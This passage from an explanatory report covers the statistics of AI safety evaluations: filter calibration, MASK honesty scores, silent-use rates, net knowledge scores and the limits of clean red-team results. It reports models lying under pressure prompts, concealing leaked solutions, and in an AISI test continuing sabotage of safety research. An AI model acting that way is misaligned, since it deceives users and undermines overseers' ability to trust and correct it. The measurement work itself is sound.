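| "Unsafe" | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| "Safe" | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Both | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 90% |

The filter is 90% confident and 90% accurate, so it has perfect confidence calibration. But a website that publishes the 1,000 messages labelled "safe" will expect 100 of them to be unsafe, when 200 are. The filter is too confident about the messages it labels "safe" and not confident enough about the ones it blocks.

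The ceiling on a group's failure rate, f/w, applies here too. The overall error rate f is 10%, and "safe" labels make up half of all labels (w = 0.5), so at most 20% of them can be wrong. This filter reaches that maximum. How tightly the guarantee limits errors for each label depends on the mix of messages. In ordinary traffic, most messages are harmless and perhaps 99% of the labels are "safe". Confidence calibration at 90% then guarantees that at most about 10.1% of the "safe" labels are wrong, but every "unsafe" label could be wrong.

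*Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) gives an example with two equally common kinds of patient. A model diagnoses the first kind with disease 1 and the second kind with disease 2, always with 60% confidence. The diagnosis is correct for 20% of the first kind and 100% of the second. The average accuracy is 60%, so the model is confidence-calibrated, even though 60% is the wrong confidence for every patient. Someone told that they probably have disease 1 wants to know how often that diagnosis is right, and the model's accuracy on disease 2 is irrelevant to them.

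Their solution is to condition on everything the model reports, both the label and the confidence. To correct an existing model, they sort past predictions of each label into bands by confidence, then replace the stated confidence in each band with the observed accuracy. With enough data, the content filter would report 100% for its "unsafe" labels and 80% for its "safe" ones. The labels would stay the same, but the website's operators could see which ones need a second check.

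The difference also appears in real classifiers. Gupta and Ramdas tested the image classifier ResNet-50 on photographs of ten kinds of object. Among predictions with 50% to 60% confidence, average accuracy nearly matched average confidence. But these predictions were right only about 20% of the time for one predicted class and about 90% for another. Across four classifiers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was often two to three times as large when they measured it separately for each predicted class.

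Researchers usually report this average gap as the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured it for nine content filters and found that even the best had average errors of 14.4% on users' prompts and 11.4% on models' responses. They used the confidence-only definition, by which the filter in the example would be "perfectly calibrated". Newer filters still have substantial errors. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report an ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for their own filter, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text.

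The confidence-only error is never larger than the top-label error, because overconfidence on one label can cancel underconfidence on another. The poor results that Liu and colleagues found are therefore also evidence of poor top-label calibration, but good results would not have established good top-label calibration. Gupta and Ramdas note that most papers use "ECE" to mean the confidence-only error, so a low ECE is weak evidence that a filter's "safe" labels are correct as often as their stated confidence implies.

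With only two labels, top-label calibration is the same as full calibration, because a filter that is 90% confident in "safe" must give "unsafe" the other 10%. With three or more labels, the two can differ. Suppose a filter always gives a 70% probability to "safe", 20% to "harassment" and 10% to "weapons", and the true shares are 70%, 0% and 30%. Its top label is right 70% of the time, so it has top-label calibration. But it isn't fully calibrated, and a team that relies on its probabilities will expect 100 messages about weapons in every 1,000 and get 300.

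### How far language models are calibrated

A language model that answers questions in its own words can phrase the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, for example, the model is 70% confident in Paris. They then checked whether the largest group was right on about 70% of the questions where the model had that level of confidence.

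In more than 650 experiments on maths, trivia and factual questions, nearly all *base models* passed this test when they answered directly. Base models are trained only to predict text. Models trained further to act as assistants were typically overconfident. Reasoning step by step often made base models underconfident on maths problems. Their most common answer was usually right, but it made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy warranted.

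Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that ordinary training removes miscalibration because the error is easy to correct. If a base model's most common answer has a 70% share but is right only 60% of the time, lowering that share would improve its predictions. The model can learn to do this if it can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. They prove part of this argument and support the rest with experiments. The argument doesn't apply to models whose later training rewards good replies instead of accurate prediction, or to problems where the model has to work through the problem before it can predict its answer. Both exceptions usually apply to commercial chatbots, so the good calibration results for base models don't carry over to them.

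The experiments establish confidence calibration, which concerns only the most common answer. If 70% of the samples name Paris and 20% name Lyon, the experiments don't show whether second-most-common answers that make up 20% of samples are right 20% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory extends to top-label calibration, but full calibration is too strong to expect in general. Correcting every possible list of probabilities would take far more adjustments than a model could learn from its training data.

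Full calibration is also hard to check, since a tester needs enough cases for every list of probabilities the model might give. If the probabilities come in steps of 10%, there are 11 possible lists for two labels, 66 for three, 1,001 for five and 92,378 for ten. Gupta and Ramdas cite earlier work that found full calibration infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five labels.

### When the top answer is enough

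*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proves which decisions each kind of calibration supports. Confidence calibration is exactly what someone needs if they will either accept the top answer or say "I don't know", and if every wrong answer is equally bad. Suppose that, for the content filter, any wrong label has a loss of 1 and sending a message to a human reviewer has a loss of 0.15. At 90% confidence, accepting the label has an expected loss of 0.10, so the website accepts it. The 200 errors in 2,000 messages give exactly that average loss, and no other cutoff on confidence would do better. However, a rule that also used the label could reduce the average loss to 0.075 by accepting every "unsafe" label and sending every message labeled "safe" to a reviewer.

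When some mistakes cost more than others, relying on confidence calibration can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose that publishing an unsafe message costs 10 and a review costs 1.5. When the model labels a message "safe" with 90% confidence, the website expects publishing to cost 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it publishes. But if 20% of these messages are actually unsafe, the expected cost is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and a review would have cost less. Most safety decisions have unequal costs, since letting dangerous content through is usually worse than blocking a harmless message.

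Full calibration supports every decision based on the stated probabilities, whatever the losses involved. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves that even a nearly calibrated model gives nearly correct expected losses if the losses are bounded. Full calibration is feasible for a filter with two labels, because a developer only has to check the "safe" and "unsafe" labels separately.

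For filters with many labels, Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise that relies on the small number of actions people usually choose between. A website might only need to choose whether to publish, block or review a message, even if its filter distinguishes 50 kinds of harm. Their method adjusts the probabilities until the expected losses are correct for every decision with that number of actions. As the number of labels increases, the amount of data it needs grows much more slowly than the amount needed for full calibration. The method improved decisions in their tests on photographs of skin lesions and everyday objects. However, the expected losses are correct only on average across all cases.

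## What an honesty score says about honesty

A model is honest if its statements match its own beliefs, even if those beliefs are wrong, and it can be dishonest while saying something true. Honesty therefore differs from calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches the facts. Developers now publish "honesty rates", but what such a rate measures depends on how the evaluators pushed the model to lie, what they counted as a lie, and how often the model had a chance to deceive anyone.

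### How MASK separates lying from being wrong

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that needs only a model's replies, so several developers' reports could in principle share it. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%).

The evaluator has to find out what the model believes. Researchers dispute whether language models believe anything in the human sense, so Ren and colleagues use a working definition: a belief is the answer a model gives consistently when it isn't pressured to answer differently. They ask a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions, add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict, or the model answers that it doesn't know, they record that it has no belief.

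They also give the model a *pressure prompt*, which describes a situation where telling the truth conflicts with another goal. This gives the model a reason to lie without using the word "lie". In an invented prompt for the poverty example, the model might be press officer to a politician who boasts of having nearly ended poverty. There are six kinds of real prompts, including requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and system prompts that reveal a fact privately while encouraging a false story.

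Another language model then extracts the answer each reply gives to the proposition. A phrase like "some people say" doesn't count as an answer. Finally, a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief.

| Belief | Statement under pressure | Result | Effect on the honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Raises it |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Lie | Lowers it |
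| Above 5% | Refusal or vague reply | Evasion | Raises it |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | Honest, but inaccurate | Raises it |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | Lie, although the statement is true | Lowers it |
| Inconsistent | Anything | No belief | Raises it |

Ren and colleagues report accuracy, the share of examples on which the model's belief is true, separately from honesty. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but had lower honesty scores (−0.60). Ranking these models by accuracy would have roughly reversed their order by honesty.

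Lying usually also requires an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues built this into the examples by choosing situations in which somebody could plausibly be deceived, but didn't check for it in each reply. They did later ask GPT-4o, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied in its replies. Excluding evasive replies, the model's answers matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This is decent evidence that the statements contradicted what the model would otherwise say, but weaker evidence of an intention to deceive.

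### Not lying and telling the truth

The honesty score is the share of examples on which the model didn't lie:

honesty score = 1 − P(lie) = P(honest) + P(evasion) + P(no belief)

A model that refused every pressure prompt would score 100% without telling anyone the truth. A model that answered every neutral question at random would too, because it would have no consistent belief to contradict. The results below are from the original 2025 tests.

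| Model | Honesty score | Told the truth | Neither | Lied | Lied at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 86.9% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 13.1% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.5% | 18.8% | 57.7% | 23.5% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.4% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 26.6% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 55.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 44.5% | 63.0% |
| Grok 2 | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 63.0% | 71.2% |

Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, has the highest honesty score of the 32 models in the full results but the lowest rate of telling the truth. Small models often fail the consistency checks for whether they hold a belief, and without a belief they can't be scored as lying. When Llama-3.2-1B did have a belief and made a definite statement, it lied 49% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

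Counting refusals as "did not lie" is reasonable, because a model that refuses to write a false press statement has arguably behaved well. But that doesn't justify giving a model credit for having no belief. Ren and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis without the examples on which a model had no belief. Larger models still tended to have lower scores, but the correlation was weaker. Publishing the rates of truthful, evasive and lying replies, along with the share of examples with no belief, would let readers choose for themselves how to count each.

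### Ten chances to lie

The last column of the table comes from a stricter version of the test, in which Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if it lied in any of the ten. They did this for 29 of the models, whose average honesty score fell from about 64% to 46%. The drop ranged from 8 percentage points for Grok 2 to 31 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, another small model.

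The scores could have fallen much further over ten runs. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been equally likely to lie on every example, it would have lied at least once on about 95% of them. It actually did so on 42%, so its lies were concentrated on certain prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's lies were more scattered, which is why it scores higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet when each prompt is run once but lower when each is run ten times.

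Some of the drop may come from the judge's mistakes, which add up over repeated runs as they do in tests for harmful replies. On 150 examples that Ren and colleagues labelled by hand, the automated pipeline matched their labels 86.4% of the time.

The stricter test's heading, "Consistently Honest Metric", also slightly overstates what the test measures. If a model never lies in ten runs, a majority vote across those runs decides whether it counts as honest or evasive. A model that tells the truth six times and dodges the question four times therefore counts as honest. The test establishes that the model did not lie in ten runs, which is a weaker property than telling the truth in all ten.

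Few users ask a model the same question ten times to try to make it lie. But a company that writes one system prompt for its chatbot puts the same pressure on the model in every conversation, and thousands of customers may read the replies. Even ten runs is a small number for testing that company's claim that its chatbot doesn't lie.

### Scores for current models

Recent Claude models score far higher on MASK than the models of early 2025. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for that model, 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If the 95.4% comes from one run per prompt, the model could lie at least once in ten runs on anywhere from 4.6% to 38% of prompts.

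The same summary gives Mythos Preview an honesty rate of 80.0% on *false premises*, a test of whether the model corrects a user who assumes something untrue. The model's "honesty rate" is therefore 95% or 80%, depending on whether the user pushes it to assert a falsehood or merely assumes one. The 92% in the headline of the news article *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) appears to be a MASK score. The article defines MASK and lists the other measures, but someone who reads only the headline would not know that the figure describes behavior under pressure or that it includes refusals.

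In September 2026, Anthropic ran 904 of the public MASK prompts on Claude Mythos 5.1, the version of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards. Its honesty rate was lower than those of the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. Anthropic traced the drop to system prompts that steer the model towards claims it has elsewhere called false. The model wrote, for example, that the moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. In its reasoning before these replies, the model acknowledged that the claims were false, but it complied because it judged the harm to be low.

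Whether writing false text on request makes the model less honest depends on who reads it. Someone who commissions a moon-landing hoax for a comedy site isn't deceived, and neither are the site's readers. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude plainly fictional or silly requests for this reason, but there is no sharp line between a silly request and a request for disinformation. The score also gives every prompt the same weight, so a false claim about the Denver airport lowers it as much as an invented medical statistic.

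Elsewhere in the same system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "somewhat more honest" than its predecessors. This finding comes from an automated audit in which other models ran about 4,100 investigations of each model and scored its conduct. Mythos 5.1 was less likely to invent the contents of files or messages or to claim it had finished work that it hadn't, and it flattered users less. It scored about the same as recent models on the other measures of misleading users, including unprompted deception.

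The two findings are compatible, because MASK measures what the model does when a prompt pushes it to say something false, while the audit mostly covers what it does unprompted. The audit is therefore more useful to a company choosing a coding assistant, and MASK to a platform that lets strangers write system prompts.

### When the model has little chance to deceive

MASK covers only false statements. A model that stays silent about something important can mislead a user just as badly without affecting its score. Anthropic tests one form of this silence with coding tasks whose solution has leaked into the files the model is working with. For instance, a newer release of the software may already contain the fix, or someone may have made the same change earlier and then reversed it. Anthropic checks whether a model that uses such an answer tells the user where it came from.

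Anthropic reports two versions of the *silent use rate*. One is the share of all tasks on which the model finds the leaked answer and uses it without saying so. The other covers only the runs in which the model found the answer. They are related by

P(silent use) = P(finds the answer) × P(silent use, given that it finds the answer)

Anthropic gives a rate of 70.1% for Mythos 5.1, without stating in that sentence whether it is the conditional rate or the rate over all tasks. The sentence follows the explanation of the conditional rate and mentions a small sample, which suggests the conditional rate, since that covers fewer runs. Either way, the conditional rate is at least 70.1%, because it is never smaller than the rate over all tasks.

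The overall rate can be low just because the model rarely finds the leaked answer. At a conditional rate of 70.1%, a model that found the answer on 10% of tasks would have an overall rate of 7%, and one that found it on half would have a rate of 35%, though both would be equally unlikely to admit to using it. A model that conceals more of what it finds can even have the lower overall rate. One that finds the answer on 5% of tasks and conceals it every time has a rate of 5%, while one that finds it on half and conceals it a fifth of the time has a rate of 10%.

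The overall rate again differs from the rate for one group, here the runs in which the model had something to disclose. This time, the model's own ability determines the size of that group, so the overall rate will rise as models get better at searching, even if their willingness to disclose stays the same. The same effect helped Llama-3.2-1B on MASK, where it had few consistent beliefs and therefore few opportunities to lie.

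Opportunities to use a leaked answer are even rarer in ordinary work than in this test, where Anthropic planted or selected one for every task. If one real task in 100 contained a leaked answer, and the model found half of them, it would use one without disclosing it on about 0.35% of tasks. That would be the right figure for estimating how much copied code ends up in a product, but poor evidence that the model credits its sources, since it would still conceal them about seven times in ten when it had any to credit.

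The conditional rate has its own weaknesses. It is based on fewer runs. With 50 runs, for example, the margin of error on a rate of 70% would be about 13 percentage points. Mythos 5.1 has a higher rate than Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, but Anthropic says the difference is not statistically significant. Models also find different answers. If one model finds only the obvious leaks while another also finds obscure ones, a difference in their conditional rates may reflect the kinds of leak they found. Comparing them on tasks where both found the answer would remove most of this problem, but would make the sample even smaller.

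### Right answers minus wrong ones

Anthropic's section on honesty also includes a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, which has questions on 41 topics. The model has to answer from memory, and it may decline. Anthropic summarizes the results as a *net score*, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, with nothing added or subtracted for declining. This can hide a large difference in how often a model misleads people, as in this invented pair:

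| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Net score | Wrong, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0.50 | 14% |
| Bold | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.50 | 22% |

The bold model gives twice as many wrong answers, but its additional correct answers cancel them out exactly. If a is the share of questions the model declines and s is its net score, the share of wrong answers is

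wrong = (1 − a − s) / 2

Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57. A model could get this score with no wrong answers (57% correct and 43% declined) or with 21.5% wrong (78.5% correct and none declined).

Its predecessor, Mythos 5, scored slightly higher, but the difference was within the margin of error. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 declined less often and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Since the net score hardly changed, the two increases must have been about the same size. Roughly speaking, the newer model answered some questions the older one would have declined, and got about half of them right. Someone who looked only at the net scores would conclude that nothing had changed, even though a user who can't check the answers would now receive more false ones.

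Subtracting wrong answers one for one assumes that a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a correct one does good. Under that rule, a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer costs λ times as much as a correct one is worth, the score becomes

correct − λ × wrong

and answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, this threshold is 75%, and the cautious model scores 0.30 against the bold model's 0.10. A student using the model to generate ideas might accept λ = 1, but a pharmacist checking a dose would want a much higher value. Publishing the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers lets each of them calculate the score they need.

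None of these scores measures honesty in MASK's sense, because a model that sincerely gives a wrong answer hasn't lied. Ren and colleagues criticize an earlier Anthropic report, from 2023, for defining its honesty tests as checks on whether a model gives accurate and factual information. A model can improve on such a test just by learning more. Declining to answer is closer to honesty, since it can be an admission of ignorance, but the net score combines it with how much the model knows.

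### Comparing models on the same prompts

An average honesty score is better for comparing models than for describing a single model. If every model gets the same prompts and the same judge, an odd mix of prompts matters less, because no model gets an easier set. Anthropic used the same public MASK prompts as in its earlier system cards. With 904 prompts, the margin of error on a rate of 90% is about two points, so a drop of five points or more is unlikely to be due to chance. A drop that large would support the claim that a model contradicts its beliefs more often than its predecessors on these prompts. The false-premises scores for Mythos Preview can't be compared this way with those in earlier cards, because Anthropic had made the test harder.

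Comparisons on the same prompts can also show whether a remedy works. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest and truthful to the system prompt of two older Llama models, the models' honesty scores rose by 12.2 and 8.8 points. This is good evidence that the instruction reduced lying on the benchmark. But the score counts a refusal the same as a truthful answer, so the increase doesn't show whether the models told the truth more often or only refused more often.

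Comparisons between older and newer models may also be skewed because the public prompts have been available since 2025. A newer model may have been trained on them, which would tend to raise its score. Ren and colleagues keep 500 examples private to detect this. Exposure to the prompts can't easily explain the result for Mythos 5.1, whose score went down.

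## What a test with no failures shows about rare failures

A system that sometimes fails can still get through a test without a failure. In the test of Claude Fable 5.1's safeguards described earlier, Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on none of 100 harmful queries. If the safeguards failed on 1% of such queries, a test of 100 would still have a 37% chance of finding no failures.

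### The rule of three

As with repeated attempts, n independent trials with a failure rate of p all pass with a probability of (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean result. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

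p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it is well known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death can rule out death rates above about 6%, but not a rate of 3%.

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful prompts, has 520 entries. If a model passes all of them, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. Over a million similar requests, that rate would produce about 5,700 harmful responses. The true number may be zero, but the test cannot distinguish between the two. A developer would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one failure in a million requests.

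The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than one test in 20 would have no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%, because that also depends on what one believed before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend stating those beliefs openly, since supposedly neutral starting points give conflicting estimates. After 520 trials without a failure, two standard ways of expressing ignorance give average estimates of 0.19% and 0.10%.

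Using the upper bound to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. Suppose a model passes 100 prompts on each of 16 equally weighted topics. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3% for each topic but 0.19% overall, because the overall bound rests on all 1,600 prompts. Averaging the 16 separate bounds would give 3%, which is far too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes how this pessimism compounds when people combine several such bounds. Picking out individual topics that had no failures causes the opposite error, too much optimism. If the true failure rate were 3% on every topic, there would be a better than even chance that at least one of the 16 would still show no failures in 100 prompts.

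The bound covers only failures that the judge recognises. If the judge catches 80% of all failures, a test of 520 prompts with no recorded failures gives an upper bound of 0.72% on the true failure rate, not 0.57%.

### How much a clean result should change one's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how well a clean result distinguishes an elevated failure rate, p₁, from an acceptable one, p₀. In most of the examples, the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, since a 50% reduction is what safety reports most often claim. The *likelihood ratio* is the chance of a clean result at the elevated rate divided by its chance at the acceptable rate:

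Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

After the test, the odds that the rate is elevated equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio Λ. A Λ near 1 leaves the odds almost unchanged, while a Λ near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. The table applies Kaur's formulas to 520 prompts, assuming the two rates were equally likely before the test.

| Rates compared | Λ for a clean result | Chance of the higher rate after no failures | Chance of the higher rate after one failure |
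|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 66% |

A clean result is weaker evidence about rarer failures. At a failure rate of 0.01%, 520 prompts would produce 0.05 failures on average, and at half that rate, 0.03. The test would almost certainly find no failures at either rate, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two rates apart.

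For rare failures, a single failure is much stronger evidence than a clean result. With 520 prompts, the two carry equal weight when the elevated rate is about 0.13%. Above that rate, the clean result is the stronger evidence, and Kaur calculates that at 1% it carries 1.4 times as much weight as one failure. At 1%, however, both results favour the lower rate, because a model with a 1% failure rate would fail on about five of the 520 prompts. One confirmed failure still refutes the claim that the model never fails.

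### What a few hundred prompts can establish

Kaur's paper is partly a defence of safety benchmarks against critics who consider them close to worthless. Solving the formula for n gives the number of clean trials needed to reduce the odds of the elevated rate by a chosen factor τ:

n ≈ −ln τ / (p₁ − p₀)

| Conclusion from a clean result | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
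| The odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with the elevated rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The columns give the failure rate an evaluator wants to rule out, which may differ from the model's true rate. For an elevated rate of 1%, AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough to support the first three conclusions. A model that failed on 1% of such prompts would have only a 0.5% chance of passing them all. Seven of the eight test suites Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts. A developer could also test each of 16 topics with 300 prompts, or 4,800 in total. If the model failed 1% of the time on a topic, that topic's test would have about a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. These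 tests would provide much of the information that an overall refusal rate leaves out.

These conclusions are useful, but "acceptable" here still means a failure rate of 0.5%, or 5,000 harmful responses per million requests. Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a rate of zero takes about half as many prompts, because the two rates are further apart.

The strength of evidence a developer needs depends on what is at stake. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O be the prior odds that the rate is elevated. Kaur shows that releasing the model after a clean result is justified if

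Λ ≤ 1 / (L × O)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds are even, the ratio must be 0.01 or less to justify release. That takes 915 clean prompts for an elevated rate of 1%, but more than 92,000 for a rate of 0.01%. Good evidence from other sources can replace some of this testing. If it has already brought the odds down to 1 to 10, a ratio of 0.1 is enough, and the 1% rate requires only 458 clean prompts.

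Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes more prompts than putting an upper bound on a single model's failure rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23%.

### Where larger benchmarks stop helping

The number of prompts required is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so any limit on testing also limits how rare a failure the tests can address. With at most 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't halve the odds that the failure rate is elevated if the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. The limit of 100,000 is an assumption, and with a million independent trials the boundary would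 fall to one in 720,000. Nobody has reliably measured the rates of particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, so Kaur does not claim that any of them lies below the boundary.

A developer can also make each trial more informative. Suppose a team of skilled attackers can get a dangerous answer from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed list of prompts, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a dangerous answer to reduce the odds as much for an elevated failure rate of 0.1%. But if the team could succeed against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third.

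These success rates are invented, and measuring real ones is difficult. The team would have to attack a reference model known to have the dangerous ability, and then one known to be acceptable. Even a high success rate on unsafe models alone doesn't show how strongly a failed attack suggests that a model is acceptable. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, even if the team sends a hundred messages, because each message builds on the replies to earlier ones. To get a second trial, a different team would have to start from scratch.

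### What counts as a trial

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but most tests contain groups of similar ones. A benchmark may have 25 paraphrases of the same request, or an evaluator may run the same prompt ten times. If the model passes one trial in a group, it will probably pass the others, so the group provides less evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

Kaur illustrates the problem with Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. On four of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response that the judge rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. This is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. If a prompt counted when any of its five responses was harmful, there were between 4 and 20 harmful responses,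 or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The rate per response is closer to what users experience, since a user receives one response at a time, not five. For one of the four prompts, about half the sampled responses were harmful, which would be very unlikely if failures were spread evenly over all the prompts.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times in each of 72 scenarios and sees no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is about ten times higher if the evaluator counts the 72 scenarios as the sample instead of the 720 runs.

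| Claim | What counts as a trial | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The average over these 72 scenarios | 720 runs | 0.4% |
| The average over new scenarios of the same kind | 72 scenarios | 4% |
| One particular scenario among the 72 | 10 runs | 26% |

All three bounds are correct for their own claims. The 4% bound allows for the possibility that each scenario either always causes a failure or never does, in which case nine of its ten runs add no information. If every scenario had the same failure rate, 0.4% would be the right bound for new scenarios too, but a test with no failures provides no evidence that the rates are the same.

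Intermediate cases depend on the correlation ρ between runs of the same scenario. Survey statisticians divide the number of runs by the *design effect*,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of runs per scenario. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.1, the 720 runs are worth about 379 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.8%. Kaur notes that this is only an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly when it is large.

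The correlation between repeated runs of the same prompt is often large. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It solved 10 of them every time and 83 never, so its results varied on only 35. The reported variances imply a correlation of about 0.66. At that level, the 720 runs in the example would provide as much information as about 104 independent runs, and the bound would be almost 3%. Harmful responses may behave differently from coding successes, but they also cluster. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that 82% of prompt-model combinations had no failures in three samples, while several prompts failed all three times.

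Changing a few details in each repetition doesn't necessarily make the runs independent. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes 2,160 runs that used ten variants of each type of scenario, with different names, values and file contents. The ten variants of each type always had the same outcome, so the researchers counted types of scenario instead of runs.

Sometimes there is more than one defensible way to count units. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an evaluation method for false alarms and found none in 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate. Dividing the same components more finely gave 54 units and an upper bound of 5.4%. The main claim used the coarser count, and the researchers had set the tolerance of 20% in advance. Choosing the unit beforehand matters because otherwise an evaluator can pick whichever unit gives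 the smallest upper bound.

Even the cautious 4% bound assumes that the 72 scenarios are like a random sample of the situations the claim covers. Evaluators usually write scenarios by hand to cover particular dangers. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), a study with seven hand-written scenarios, therefore reports the observed results without estimating a rate for any wider population.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports no unprompted sabotage by any of four Claude models in a suite of 297 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on each model's rate of unprompted sabotage is about 1%. At that rate, a model would attempt sabotage about 100 times over 10,000 research tasks.

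However, the scenarios are not fully independent. They combine a limited number of research aims and methods, and vary whether the research threatens to replace the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the suite, which AISI built the same way and which also found no confirmed sabotage. If a model would sabotage only research into weakening its self-preservation, for example, the scenarios with other aims would provide almost no evidence about that. The bound for sabotage of such research would depend on the number of scenarios with that aim and could be far above 1%.

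AISI also ran a test that made sabotage more likely by giving each model a task history in which sabotage had already begun. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, while Opus 4.7 never did. The test revealed a difference between two models that had both shown no unprompted sabotage. AISI cautions that such histories may never arise in practice, so the 7% is not an estimate of how often Mythos Preview would start sabotaging research on its own.

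### Forecasting the worst of many queries

The rule of three uses only whether each trial passed or failed. But two queries that both got safe replies may have very different chances of getting a harmful one, such as one in 1,000 and one in a billion. The earlier section on output distributions called this chance the query risk, p. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the query risks measured in a test to predict the highest query risk in a much larger deployment.

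They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test. They plot each of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, then fit a straight line. To forecast the worst of n queries, they extend the line to the score that one query in n should exceed.

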